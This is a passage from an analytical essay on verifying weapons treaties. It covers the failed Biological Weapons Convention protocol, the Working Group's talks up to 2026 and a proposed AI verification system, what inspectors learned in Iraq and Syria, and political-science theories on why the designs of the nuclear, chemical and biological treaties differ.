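| Continuous monitoring by personnel | Inspectors would stay at a site to watch it |

Only interviewing and medical examination sought evidence from a site's staff. Medical examination was the more original idea, because someone can lie about working with anthrax more easily than hide the antibodies. It was also intrusive, and a worker with antibodies might have been vaccinated for work on defending the country against an attack. None of the five would have involved counting a country's microbiologists or tracking them from job to job.

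The other 16 measures dealt with documents, places and things. Some used information from governments, such as declarations, notifications, laws and trade figures. Others used satellites, aircraft or ground sensors. Inspectors could also visit a site to look around, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or leave instruments running. They could do some of the sampling, auditing and observation from outside the site.

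VEREX concluded that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty, but acknowledged that some of the technology was not yet good enough or not on sale. Combinations are important in biology because nearly every sign of a weapons programme has an innocent explanation when taken alone. A large fermenter, a vaccinated workforce and a gap in the production records might each mean nothing, but all three at one site would be more suspicious.

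### The draft protocol and the trials

In 1994 the members set up a second body, the Ad Hoc Group, to turn these ideas into a legally binding protocol. As Revill and colleagues describe, it met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 and produced a text with square brackets around the disputed wording. The last version still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets. In 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, replaced that text with his own compromise draft.

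Tóth's draft had three parts. Members would first have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other sites that worked with listed germs. Small teams of inspectors from a new organisation would then have made friendly visits to some of the declared sites, chosen at random, giving about two weeks' notice and staying no more than two days. Finally, a member could have requested an investigation of an outbreak that looked deliberate or a facility it suspected.

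The random visits were meant mainly to encourage careful declarations. They would have been unlikely to catch a government that was hiding weapons work, because two weeks' notice is long enough to clean a fermenter and rehearse the staff. To catch such a government, the draft relied on investigations, which depended on another government suspecting a violation and being willing to act.

Several governments held trial inspections during the talks. Canada and the Netherlands jointly inspected a large vaccine plant, Britain held practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites, and Australia and Brazil were among the other countries that ran trials. They generally reported that a few specialists could judge within days whether a plant's work matched its declaration, mostly by talking to staff, looking at equipment and reading records, without learning trade secrets. Sampling was more of a problem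 because a company's most valuable secret might be the microbe in the sample.

These results did more to address the industry's worries than to show whether inspectors could detect cheating. The trials took place at plants that complied with the ban and whose owners had volunteered, so they measured how much trouble a visit caused but not how often it would expose a violation. The closest thing to a trial at a guilty site was the visit to Biopreparat, where the hosts obstructed the inspectors, who had a defector's help.

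### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, and that more work on the text would not change this. The United States objected that equipment suitable for making biological weapons was so widespread that inspectors would see only a small share of the places that had it, and a cheat could work in one of the others. It also objected that visits would put at risk the secrets of American companies and of the country's biodefence programme. It argued that an ineffective protocol could be worse than none, because a government that passed its inspections would seem innocent even if it was not.

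Revill and colleagues point out that other major powers shared some of these concerns. Most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" in the talks and spoke instead of enhancing confidence in compliance. But the American position decided the outcome, and the American drug and biotechnology industries had opposed intrusive inspections throughout. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, has contrasted these industries with the chemical companies, which felt some "historical guilt" about their part in chemical weapons.

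In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed some of what the United States had been reluctant to show visitors. A defence agency had built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment bought openly, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The CIA had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said this work was defensive and therefore legal. The Nevada plant supported the American argument that suitable equipment was widely available. The secrecy of both projects also suggested that the United States was protecting government secrets as well as commercial ones.

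Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, and two British academics, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, replied to Mahley point by point. They argued that the United States was comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the real alternative was a treaty with no verification. They said no single visit had to catch a cheat, because declarations, visits and investigations would together build confidence over many years. They also argued that the draft protected company secrets at least as well as the chemical treaty, which the United States had already joined. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, of the Federation of American Scientists, added that American negotiators had insisted on many of the limits that made the draft weak.

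The two sides disagreed partly about how much a visit that found nothing should reassure anyone. Like a challenge inspection that finds nothing, it should reassure them only a little. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a site is making weapons, and that a short visit would expose one guilty site in five, a visit that finds nothing should lower its estimate only to about 8%. The Americans feared that politicians would treat such a visit as proof of innocence.

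Pearson, Dando and Sims could reply that each clean visit adds reassurance. Five would bring the estimate down to about 3.5%, if each had an independent chance of finding something. But staff who had fooled the first team would probably know how to fool the next four, so the true figure would be higher.

The critics had the stronger argument about company secrets, because the trials supported it. The United States was right that the visits would seldom have caught a determined cheat, but its argument was weaker against the draft's investigations. When Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments had strong evidence about particular institutes but no agreed right to inspect them, and had to bargain privately for more than a year before they got in. A protocol would have given them a procedure, though the Soviet Union might not have respected it, since its officials obstructed even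 the visits they had agreed to.

### What members do now

The treaty's members never revived the protocol. At a review conference in December 2001, the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting was suspended for a year. Since then, members have relied mainly on exchanges of information and on the treaty's original complaint procedures.

The exchanges are annual reports called confidence-building measures. They cover high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks and, since 1991, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. According to CBW Events (2025), Richard Guthrie's reporting service on the treaty's meetings, members had filed 117 reports that year by December 2025, the sixth annual record in a row. That is about 62% of the 189 members, up from a third in 1991.

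But nobody checks whether the reports are true, and a member that files nothing faces no penalty. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange in 1987, while Biopreparat was still developing weapons. The Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva, collects the reports. It has four staff, one in a temporary post, and no mandate to inspect.

A member with a serious suspicion can still complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia has done so formally. In October 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but even if a complaint against a permanent member were well founded, that member could veto the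 investigation. Under a separate arrangement, the UN Secretary-General can now send experts to investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not to look for secret production.

### The Working Group's last draft

In 2022 Revill and colleagues questioned whether members should try to revive the 2001 protocol, since the science and the politics had changed. They suggested that a new expert group reassess the technology, including methods of tracing a germ to its source and the use of public data. They also wanted clearer procedures for complaints, arguing that good detection tools are of little use without agreement on when to use them.

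The members took a small step in this direction later that year, when their ninth review conference set up a Working Group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. Verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, like most bodies under the treaty, so any one member can block its recommendations.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, proposed another group on compliance and verification, but no inspections. The new group would consider on-site and off-site measures, mandatory declarations, ways to investigate allegations quickly, and whether the treaty needs its own agency. The draft also encouraged members to run practice inspections with industry, as several had done in the 1990s, and to expand the Implementation Support Unit to seven people.

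*The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that by February 2026 nobody disputed that the new group should exist, but members disagreed about what it should cover. The United States wanted to confine verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Some others wanted it to extend to Article X, on sharing technology for peaceful purposes, so that a country could also complain when a richer one refused to sell it equipment. In an older dispute over legal force, some members say voluntary verification cannot work, while others want to keep non-binding measures as an option.

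Members settled much of this in August with a compromise from the Dutch delegation. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the new wording follows the structure of Article I. The new group would discuss prohibited activities, then germs and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch delegate said the wording was meant to avoid telling the experts too much about what to discuss. This made agreement possible but postponed the hard choices, such as whether inspectors could interview staff.

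The latest version of the whole report, the seventh revision, is dated 27 August 2026. By then members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because members can withdraw their agreement to any part if the whole fails. Some of the hardest remaining disputes had little to do with verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, where countries that want easier access to technology oppose those that want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

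The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process might implode without agreement.

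Even if states agreed, inspectors would not come soon. The tenth review conference would have to set up the verification group in 2027, and under the draft of October 2025 that group would report to the eleventh, due in 2032. CBW Events (2025) expected substantive negotiations only after that, so the treaty will probably pass its sixtieth anniversary without a verification system.

### An AI verification system

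President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain what data the system would use or who would run it.

No detailed American design appears to have followed. The Working Group's chair circulated a draft report eight days after the speech. Its section on verification did not mention AI, although under the draft the proposed group would consider whether new technology could make new measures possible. The closest thing to a follow-up was a lunchtime panel that the United States and Germany organised in Geneva on 19 August 2026. According to the programme published by UNODA, the panel would discuss near-term uses of AI in applying the treaty, and longer-term ones "once AI models are more mature"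 and useful data is easier to get.

Models have become much more capable since the speech, so the shortage of data is probably the greater obstacle. Software could compare members' annual reports with scientific papers, company records and equipment sales, much as nuclear analysts compare a state's declarations with its publications. It might flag a vaccine institute that buys far more growth medium than its output requires. But 72 members had not filed a report for 2025 by that December, and a state with a secret programme would try to keep its purchases and results out of public records.

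Even a good system would identify suspicious sites without proving a violation. It would also raise false alarms, as would tracking nuclear scientists. If 10,000 sites had suitable equipment and the software wrongly flagged just 1% of them, its list would include about 100 innocent sites. Somebody would then have to visit every site on the list, but the treaty gives nobody the right to do so.

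## What papers and people revealed in Iraq and Syria

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let inspectors into any site they named. Members of the biological treaty have never agreed to give inspectors that right. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the chemical and biological weapons and the longer-range missiles.

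Iraq is close to a controlled comparison because the same government faced inspectors with similar powers in all three fields at the same time. Differences in what exposed each programme therefore probably come from the weapons and not from the country or the treaty. The obvious flaw in the comparison is that Iraq did not hide the three programmes equally. It could hardly deny having chemical weapons, since it had used them against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, but it denied having biological weapons or any plan for a nuclear one.

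| Field | Iraq's first account | What broke it | What Iraq admitted after August 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No weapons programme | Photographs of enrichment equipment, then seized documents | A rushed plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel |
| Chemical | A large stockpile, but none of the nerve agent VX | Purchase records for VX ingredients | About 3.9 tonnes of VX |
| Biological | No weapons | Imports of growth medium that Iraq could not explain | Bombs and missile warheads filled with germs and toxins |

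### Equipment on trucks and files in an office

In June 1991 nuclear inspectors were chasing heavy equipment that Iraq kept moving between military sites. They caught up with it near Falluja, where Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors photographed trucks carrying parts of calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with powerful magnets. An Iraqi defector had recently told American officials that Iraq was using calutrons, which most Western analysts had assumed were too wasteful for anyone to use again. The United States had used them to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology.

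Nine days later Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment, but it still denied that the uranium was for a bomb. The photographs could not disprove that, but papers did. In September a team led by David Kay searched offices in Baghdad and found a progress report on weapon design work at al-Atheer, which Iraq had presented as a centre for materials research. Kay's deputy was Robert Gallucci, who the following year estimated how many people in the former Soviet Union could direct a nuclear weapons programme.

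The files also included personnel records. Iraqi officials demanded the papers back, saying the records would put staff in danger, and surrounded the inspectors in a car park for four days. The team refused to hand over the papers and sent key pages abroad by satellite link. The personnel records gave inspectors names to ask for, but the proof of the organisation's purpose came from the progress report.

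### Counting the chemical arsenal

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, about 690 tonnes of agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients, much of it at al-Muthanna, the main production site. Inspectors could count what was left, but they needed records to work out how much there used to be. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed many other weapons in the summer of 1991, but it could produce few documents to prove it.

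In July 1998, an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical bombs that Iraq had used in its war with Iran, but Iraqi officials took it from her. They did not hand it over until late 2002. It showed that the air force had dropped about 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, 6,500 fewer than the 19,500 Iraq had declared. The missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

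Hans Blix, who by then headed UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that nobody could exclude the possibility. No investigator has found those bombs since. The document was genuine but may have been incomplete, and it made Iraq look more dangerous than it was.

### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

Biological weapons inspectors had almost nothing to count at first, because Iraq admitted only to a small military research project and claimed that its main production plant, al-Hakam, made animal feed. Inspectors who visited al-Hakam were suspicious but could not prove that it made anything else.

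They made progress by looking for what a germ factory would have to buy. Bacteria need a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, mostly in 1988. Iraq could account for about 22 tonnes:

*unexplained growth medium = imports − known use and remaining stock = 39 − 22 = 17 tonnes*

Iraqi officials said that hospitals had needed the imported growth medium for diagnostic tests. UNSCOM estimated the country's civilian needs at less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. Hospitals also buy growth medium in small packets because it spoils once opened, but Iraq had bought it in large drums. On 1 July 1995, after months of questions about the imports, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons.

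This was a much cruder version of the material balance that nuclear inspectors draw up. It could show that something was wrong but not how much anthrax Iraq had made, because the yield depends on the skill of the people running the fermenters. It also worked only because Iraq had ordered growth medium in bulk from foreign companies that kept their invoices, so a country that made its own might have passed the same test.

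### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries. In August 1995 he defected to Jordan, and the Iraqi government panicked about what he might say. It invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad, blamed Kamel for hiding the truth and directed inspectors to a chicken farm he owned. In a shed there, they found about 150 boxes containing more than half a million pages on all the banned programmes.

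Iraq now admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the war. It also admitted that it had made VX, and that in August 1990 it had planned to extract enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb within months.

Kamel may have contributed more by defecting than through the information he gave. Iraq had admitted its biological programme five weeks before he left, and most of the later revelations came from papers that the government released because it was afraid of him. Even so, people often cite him as proof that defectors reveal what inspectors cannot, as Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, did in August 2002.

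Kamel's testimony was also inconvenient for Cheney's argument. Ekéus and two colleagues questioned him in Amman on 22 August, and he told them that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons after the war, on his orders. The notes of the interview stayed confidential until early 2003, when the press obtained them a few weeks before the invasion. Kamel had gone home in February 1996 on a promise of pardon, and Iraqi gunmen killed him within days.

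### Interviews and staff lists in 2002 and 2003

Officials from the Iraqi agency that dealt with inspectors usually sat in on UNSCOM's interviews, sometimes with the witness's superiors, and everyone in the room knew the government's position. Inspectors could not expect anyone to volunteer a secret, but they could still learn from contradictions between witnesses, or between a witness and a document.

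The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for four years. In November 2002 the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave inspectors more power over people than any arms control treaty does. Iraq had to name everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on its banned programmes. Inspectors could interview anyone without an Iraqi official present, and could take witnesses and their families abroad for the interviews.

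At the end of December, Iraq supplied the names of about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Blix pointed out that UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 from interviews and documents. Iraq added some 80 names after he complained. In February it produced a shorter list that Blix thought more useful, naming 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. The inspectors needed witnesses to that disputed event more than they needed to know where every Iraqi chemist worked.

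Getting those witnesses to talk freely was harder. At first, every scientist UNMOVIC approached insisted on having an official in the room. Others wanted the interview taped, presumably to prove to the government what they had said. By 7 March 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix said that inspectors could hardly rule out pressure on witnesses inside Iraq, and that he would soon ask for interviews abroad. The invasion began on 20 March, before any interviews abroad took place.

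Interviews abroad might not have solved the problem anyway. A scientist could take a spouse and children out of the country, but probably not parents, brothers and cousins. Anyone who asked to leave with a large family would have looked as if they had something to reveal.

### Why nobody believed the truth

The Iraqi scientists who said the stocks were gone were mostly right. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that took over the search after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. Over the following years, American troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were corroded leftovers from before 1991.

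Governments had good reason to discount what the scientists said. A frightened scientist would have given the same account whether or not it was true. Iraq had also lied about its nuclear, chemical and biological programs, and had usually confessed only when someone produced evidence. It had secretly destroyed weapons that it should have destroyed in front of inspectors.

A scientist's denial that Iraq has hidden stocks is weak evidence when an official is in the room. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the stocks exist. If there are none, every scientist will say so. If there are some, 95% of scientists will still deny it with an official present, and perhaps 60% in a safe place abroad. On these figures, one scientist's denial would lower the inspector's estimate to about 49% with the official present and about 38% abroad.

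| Where the scientist denies it | Chance of hidden stocks before | Chance after one denial |
|---|---|---|
| In Baghdad, with an official present | 50% | 49% |
| Abroad, with family | 50% | 38% |

The percentages are invented, but the supervised denial provides almost no evidence with any plausible numbers. Ten such denials would provide little more evidence than one if all ten scientists feared the same government.

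Fear also led Iraqis to give false details about things that had really happened. Rihab Taha, the British-trained microbiologist who had run much of the biological programme, told American interrogators after the invasion that her staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991. They had never admitted it because they were afraid of how he would react. Inspectors had therefore been trying to confirm a real act of destruction from a false account of it. UNMOVIC's experts doubted that soil tests could show how much anthrax had been poured on the ground twelve years earlier, so they had to rely on documents and on people who were too scared to give an accurate account.

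Some witnesses did hide things. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on gas centrifuges, buried drawings and components in his Baghdad garden after the 1991 war. Inspectors interviewed him more than once, but he did not mention them. He handed them to the Americans in June 2003. A document search and repeated interviews had both failed to uncover drawings and parts that a future programme could have used, though the find does not show that Iraq had restarted its programme.

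Meanwhile, governments did believe a false story from an Iraqi who had nothing to fear from Baghdad. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer whom intelligence services code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile factories for biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, relied on his account at the Security Council in February 2003. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. Moving witnesses abroad removes fear of their government as a reason to lie, but can add other reasons, such as the hope of getting a visa or bringing down that government.

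Papers can be false too. In 2003 the IAEA received documents that supposedly recorded an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Its staff quickly found that they were forged, partly because one letter bore the name of a minister who had left office about ten years before its date. An inspector can check a signature against public records in an afternoon, but al-Janabi's story went unrefuted for years, in part because German intelligence did not let the Americans question him directly.

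The IAEA could be fairly sure that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme, because enriching uranium would have needed plants and equipment that inspectors could look for. By March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections and found no evidence of active chemical or biological programmes either. But it could not explain what had happened to the old stocks, because that depended on testimony.

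### Syria's first declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Jordan Times reports that Syria admitted to having more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and agreed to hand them over. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, reports that Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, although the OPCW now counts 26 declared locations.

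Syria's declared chemical weapons program was dismantled quickly for a country at war. By 6 December 2013, inspectors had verified that Syria had destroyed every empty chemical munition it had declared, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mission Update* (2013). The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors eventually verified that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

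All of this concerned only what Syria had declared. From 2014, a special OPCW team found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and the organisation said repeatedly that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. The team raised 26 issues and resolved seven. OPCW (2024) reported in December 2024 that the other 19 involved significant amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might never have declared, and declared weapons whose fate nobody could verify.

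President Bashar al-Assad's government delayed talks with the OPCW without refusing them. According to Al-Bab (2021), the OPCW proposed a round of consultations for May that year. Syria replied in August, suggested October, and then denied a visa to a team member who had visited many times in the previous seven years. The OPCW offered a short meeting in The Hague instead, but said this could not replace work in Syria.

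For ten years, the OPCW correctly maintained that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it could not say what was missing. Its inspectors could spot contradictions from samples and paperwork. Only people inside the programme could explain them, and those people still worked for Assad.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, two months later, and inspectors began visiting sites in March 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (late May 2026) says more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By then, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and held several rounds of interviews with the programme's former experts.

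The OPCW reported in *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) that the interviews gave it more evidence that the old government had not declared its whole programme. It has not published what the experts said or how many it questioned. This secrecy is sensible while investigations continue, but outsiders cannot judge how much the interviews added to what inspectors already suspected.

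In January 2026 Syrian officials gave the inspectors 34 sealed boxes of documents, and in March they handed over another three, which held more than 7,500 pages. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria told the Security Council in June that it had handed over more than 60,000 pages in all. Syria is an interested party, but the figure is plausible, since 37 boxes as full as the three from March would hold about 90,000 pages. The OPCW has also asked for military logs, daily reports and flight records to investigate particular attacks. These are the same kind of record as the Iraqi air force document, and someone will have to check that they are complete before drawing conclusions from what they don't contain.

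In May 2026 a team went to several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of chemical munitions, some separately stored chemicals and equipment, and thousands more pages of documents. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used in two attacks in 2017, and the rockets were the type fired at Ghouta. The British delegate at the Security Council called this further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

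According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting on 3 September, Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two stores. In August inspectors checked that the inventories matched the new declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

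The 42 bombs were empty, so destroying them removed little immediate danger. They mattered as evidence, because a government can more easily dispute a former expert's account of a hidden stockpile than bombs that inspectors have counted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the new government's help with access and documents, but the OPCW has not said whether a witness, a paper or earlier intelligence led the team to those sites.

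Syria has since announced more progress. In November, a minister told the convention's members that Syria had destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), an article from the state news agency. The government wants the case closed, so its announcements need confirmation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, cited the 42 bombs verified in August when she described progress in Syria the same week.

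### Evidence that disappears

A friendly government cannot always protect the evidence. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials traced them to a local scrapyard, which had reportedly destroyed them, according to a briefing transcribed in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The army opened an investigation. Someone may have taken the cylinders only for the metal, but inspectors can no longer find out what they had contained.

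The director-general warned in OPCW (2025) that many of the suspected sites are unguarded and that some have been hit in air raids by another country. Syria told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had forced inspectors to cancel visits. The inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of fighting in the region, and did not resume visits until the spring. They reached a little over 20 locations in the first 14 months. At that pace, visiting 100 more would take nearly six years.

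Witnesses may become harder to use as well. Syrian scientists no longer have to fear Assad's government if they tell the truth, but some now risk prosecution. By June 2026 the authorities had arrested 18 people over the chemical programme, including technical officials, and the government says it is preparing the first trial. The victims have waited a long time for this, but a chemist who expects to be prosecuted has a reason to stay silent or to blame colleagues who are dead or abroad. South Africa had reduced this problem by keeping its foreign suppliers off limits to inspectors.

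### What it took to learn the truth

Nuclear inspectors depended least on a change of government. While Saddam Hussein was still in power, they found the programme, read its files and, twelve years later, correctly judged that it had not resumed. They did need Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the extraordinary access that came with it. A defector helped at the beginning by describing the calutrons, and Obeidi helped at the end by digging up what he had buried in his garden, but neither changed the main finding.

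Foreign suppliers' invoices were enough to end Iraq's denial of a biological weapons programme while its government was still in power. Getting an account of what had happened to the anthrax took an invasion, because the few people who knew were afraid to say. They gave that account as detainees, to their captors. It is consistent with the absence of any stockpile, but nobody can measure the anthrax to confirm it.

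Chemical weapons fall between nuclear and biological weapons in how much physical inspection can reveal. In both countries, inspectors could count the shells and analyse the barrels they were shown, but they needed insiders or archives to learn about the rest. Syria's old government withheld most of that help for eleven years, although it was bound by both the Chemical Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution. The hidden munitions were found only after it fell.

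Long staff lists contributed surprisingly little in any of these cases. Iraq's list of 400 names was incomplete, yet still too long to be useful. But the 83 people who had been present at the destruction in 1991 could have settled a question that helped lead to war, if they had been free to speak.

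## Whether the spread of expertise explains the different designs

Iraq had to admit nuclear, chemical and biological inspectors after 1991 because it had lost a war, regardless of how many people knew how to enrich uranium or grow bacteria. Inspections under a treaty, by contrast, require governments' consent, which they have given under the nuclear and chemical treaties but never under the biological one.

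The usual explanation for the different designs is that few people could build nuclear weapons, whereas chemists and biologists were common. If the spread of expertise caused the difference, inspection should be weakest in the fields where expertise is most widespread, and it should weaken within a field as more people acquire that expertise.

### What differed when governments signed

| | Nuclear, 1968 | Biological, 1972 | Chemical, 1993 |
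|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of skills | Five countries had tested a bomb; civil nuclear training was growing | General training common, weapons experience rare | General training common, weapons experience rare |
| Countable material | Plutonium and enriched uranium | None | Some listed chemicals, many with ordinary uses |
| Distinctive sites | Plants large and few, but civil and military ones look alike | Medical laboratories use the same equipment | Multipurpose plants can make weapons agents |
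| Military value | Very high | Low in American eyes, higher in Soviet ones | Limited to a narrow range of tasks |
| Industry's stance | Feared espionage, but could live with limited inspections | No genetic engineering industry yet | Helped to write the rules |
| Great-power relations | Both superpowers wanted to keep others from getting the bomb | Détente, but Moscow refused inspectors | Cold War over; Moscow had accepted inspections in 1987 |
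| Result | Inspectors in states without the bomb | No inspectors | Inspectors in all member states |

Nuclear and biological weapons differ in almost every row of the table, so comparing them cannot show that the spread of expertise led to different verification designs. Biological weapons also lack a countable material, which would explain the different designs equally well. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, points out that inventories of germs achieve little because the agents multiply and most of them also occur in nature. That would be true even if there were very few microbiologists.

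The distinctiveness of nuclear sites is a less convincing explanation for the different designs. *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Paris, 2002) contrasts biology with nuclear weapons, which it says need dedicated facilities, but the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Inspectors can keep track of enrichment plants because the plants are large and few, even though their purpose is not obvious from outside.

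### Telling weapons from ordinary industry

The American political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe build a general theory from this problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that the prospects for an arms agreement depend on two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, whether the two uses share a development path, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

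When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, governments need closer inspection to catch a cheat. When the technology is also in use everywhere, close inspection gives away more secrets, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others. Governments can therefore accept intrusive inspections of a technology that is ambiguous but isolated. They can do without inspectors for one that is easy to recognise, such as a battleship, which has heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship has. But when a technology is both ambiguous and in use everywhere, the inspections they need would reveal too much for them to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies and found that governments had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the zone, including drones and cyber weapons.

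Nuclear technology fits the theory well. It is ambiguous, but its uses are few and mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets. They mentioned no danger to military secrets, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

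The theory has more trouble separating chemistry from biology. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give the two fields the same scores for the years when the treaties were made. In both, weapons work is hard to tell apart from peaceful work, and the field is isolated within the armed forces but widespread in the civilian economy. So these two properties alone cannot explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological treaty does not.

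Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference between the chemical and biological designs to how much each industry's secrets mattered. The chemical industry was mature and already used to government inspectors, so it had relatively few secrets that would help a competitor. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and wanted to protect them. This plausibly explains why the United States rejected the inspection protocol in 2001, a decision Wasil and colleagues also attribute to concern about proprietary information.

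The spread of expertise poorly explains why the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. Vaynman and Volpe date biology's spread through the economy from the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, but they also say the decisive change was genetic engineering, which began in 1973. American regulators did not approve the first genetically engineered drug until 1982, and had approved more than 125 by 2000. If the change came in 1973, the treaty belongs to the earlier period, when biology scored the same as nuclear technology and governments should have been able to accept inspections.

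In their defence, Vaynman and Volpe report that the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention already knew how widely laboratories and companies were using biology, and thought effective inspections would be too intrusive. They also concede that other factors mattered in 1972, especially the American belief that the Soviet Union had little to gain by cheating. They rate the biological case as only moderate support for their theory.

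### Enough transparency, but not too much

Vaynman had earlier worked on a mathematical model with Andrew Coe, another political scientist. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though both should prefer a deal because arming often leaves them poorer and no safer. They argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

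In the model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. A deal must give the watcher a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. But inspectors must not learn so much about the watched state's weaknesses that the watcher would do better to attack it or build up its own forces. If deterring cheating requires more transparency than is safe, no deal with inspectors is possible.

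Expertise enters through the requirement to deter cheating. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, a state will keep to the deal if:

*chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the weapon − cost of trying*

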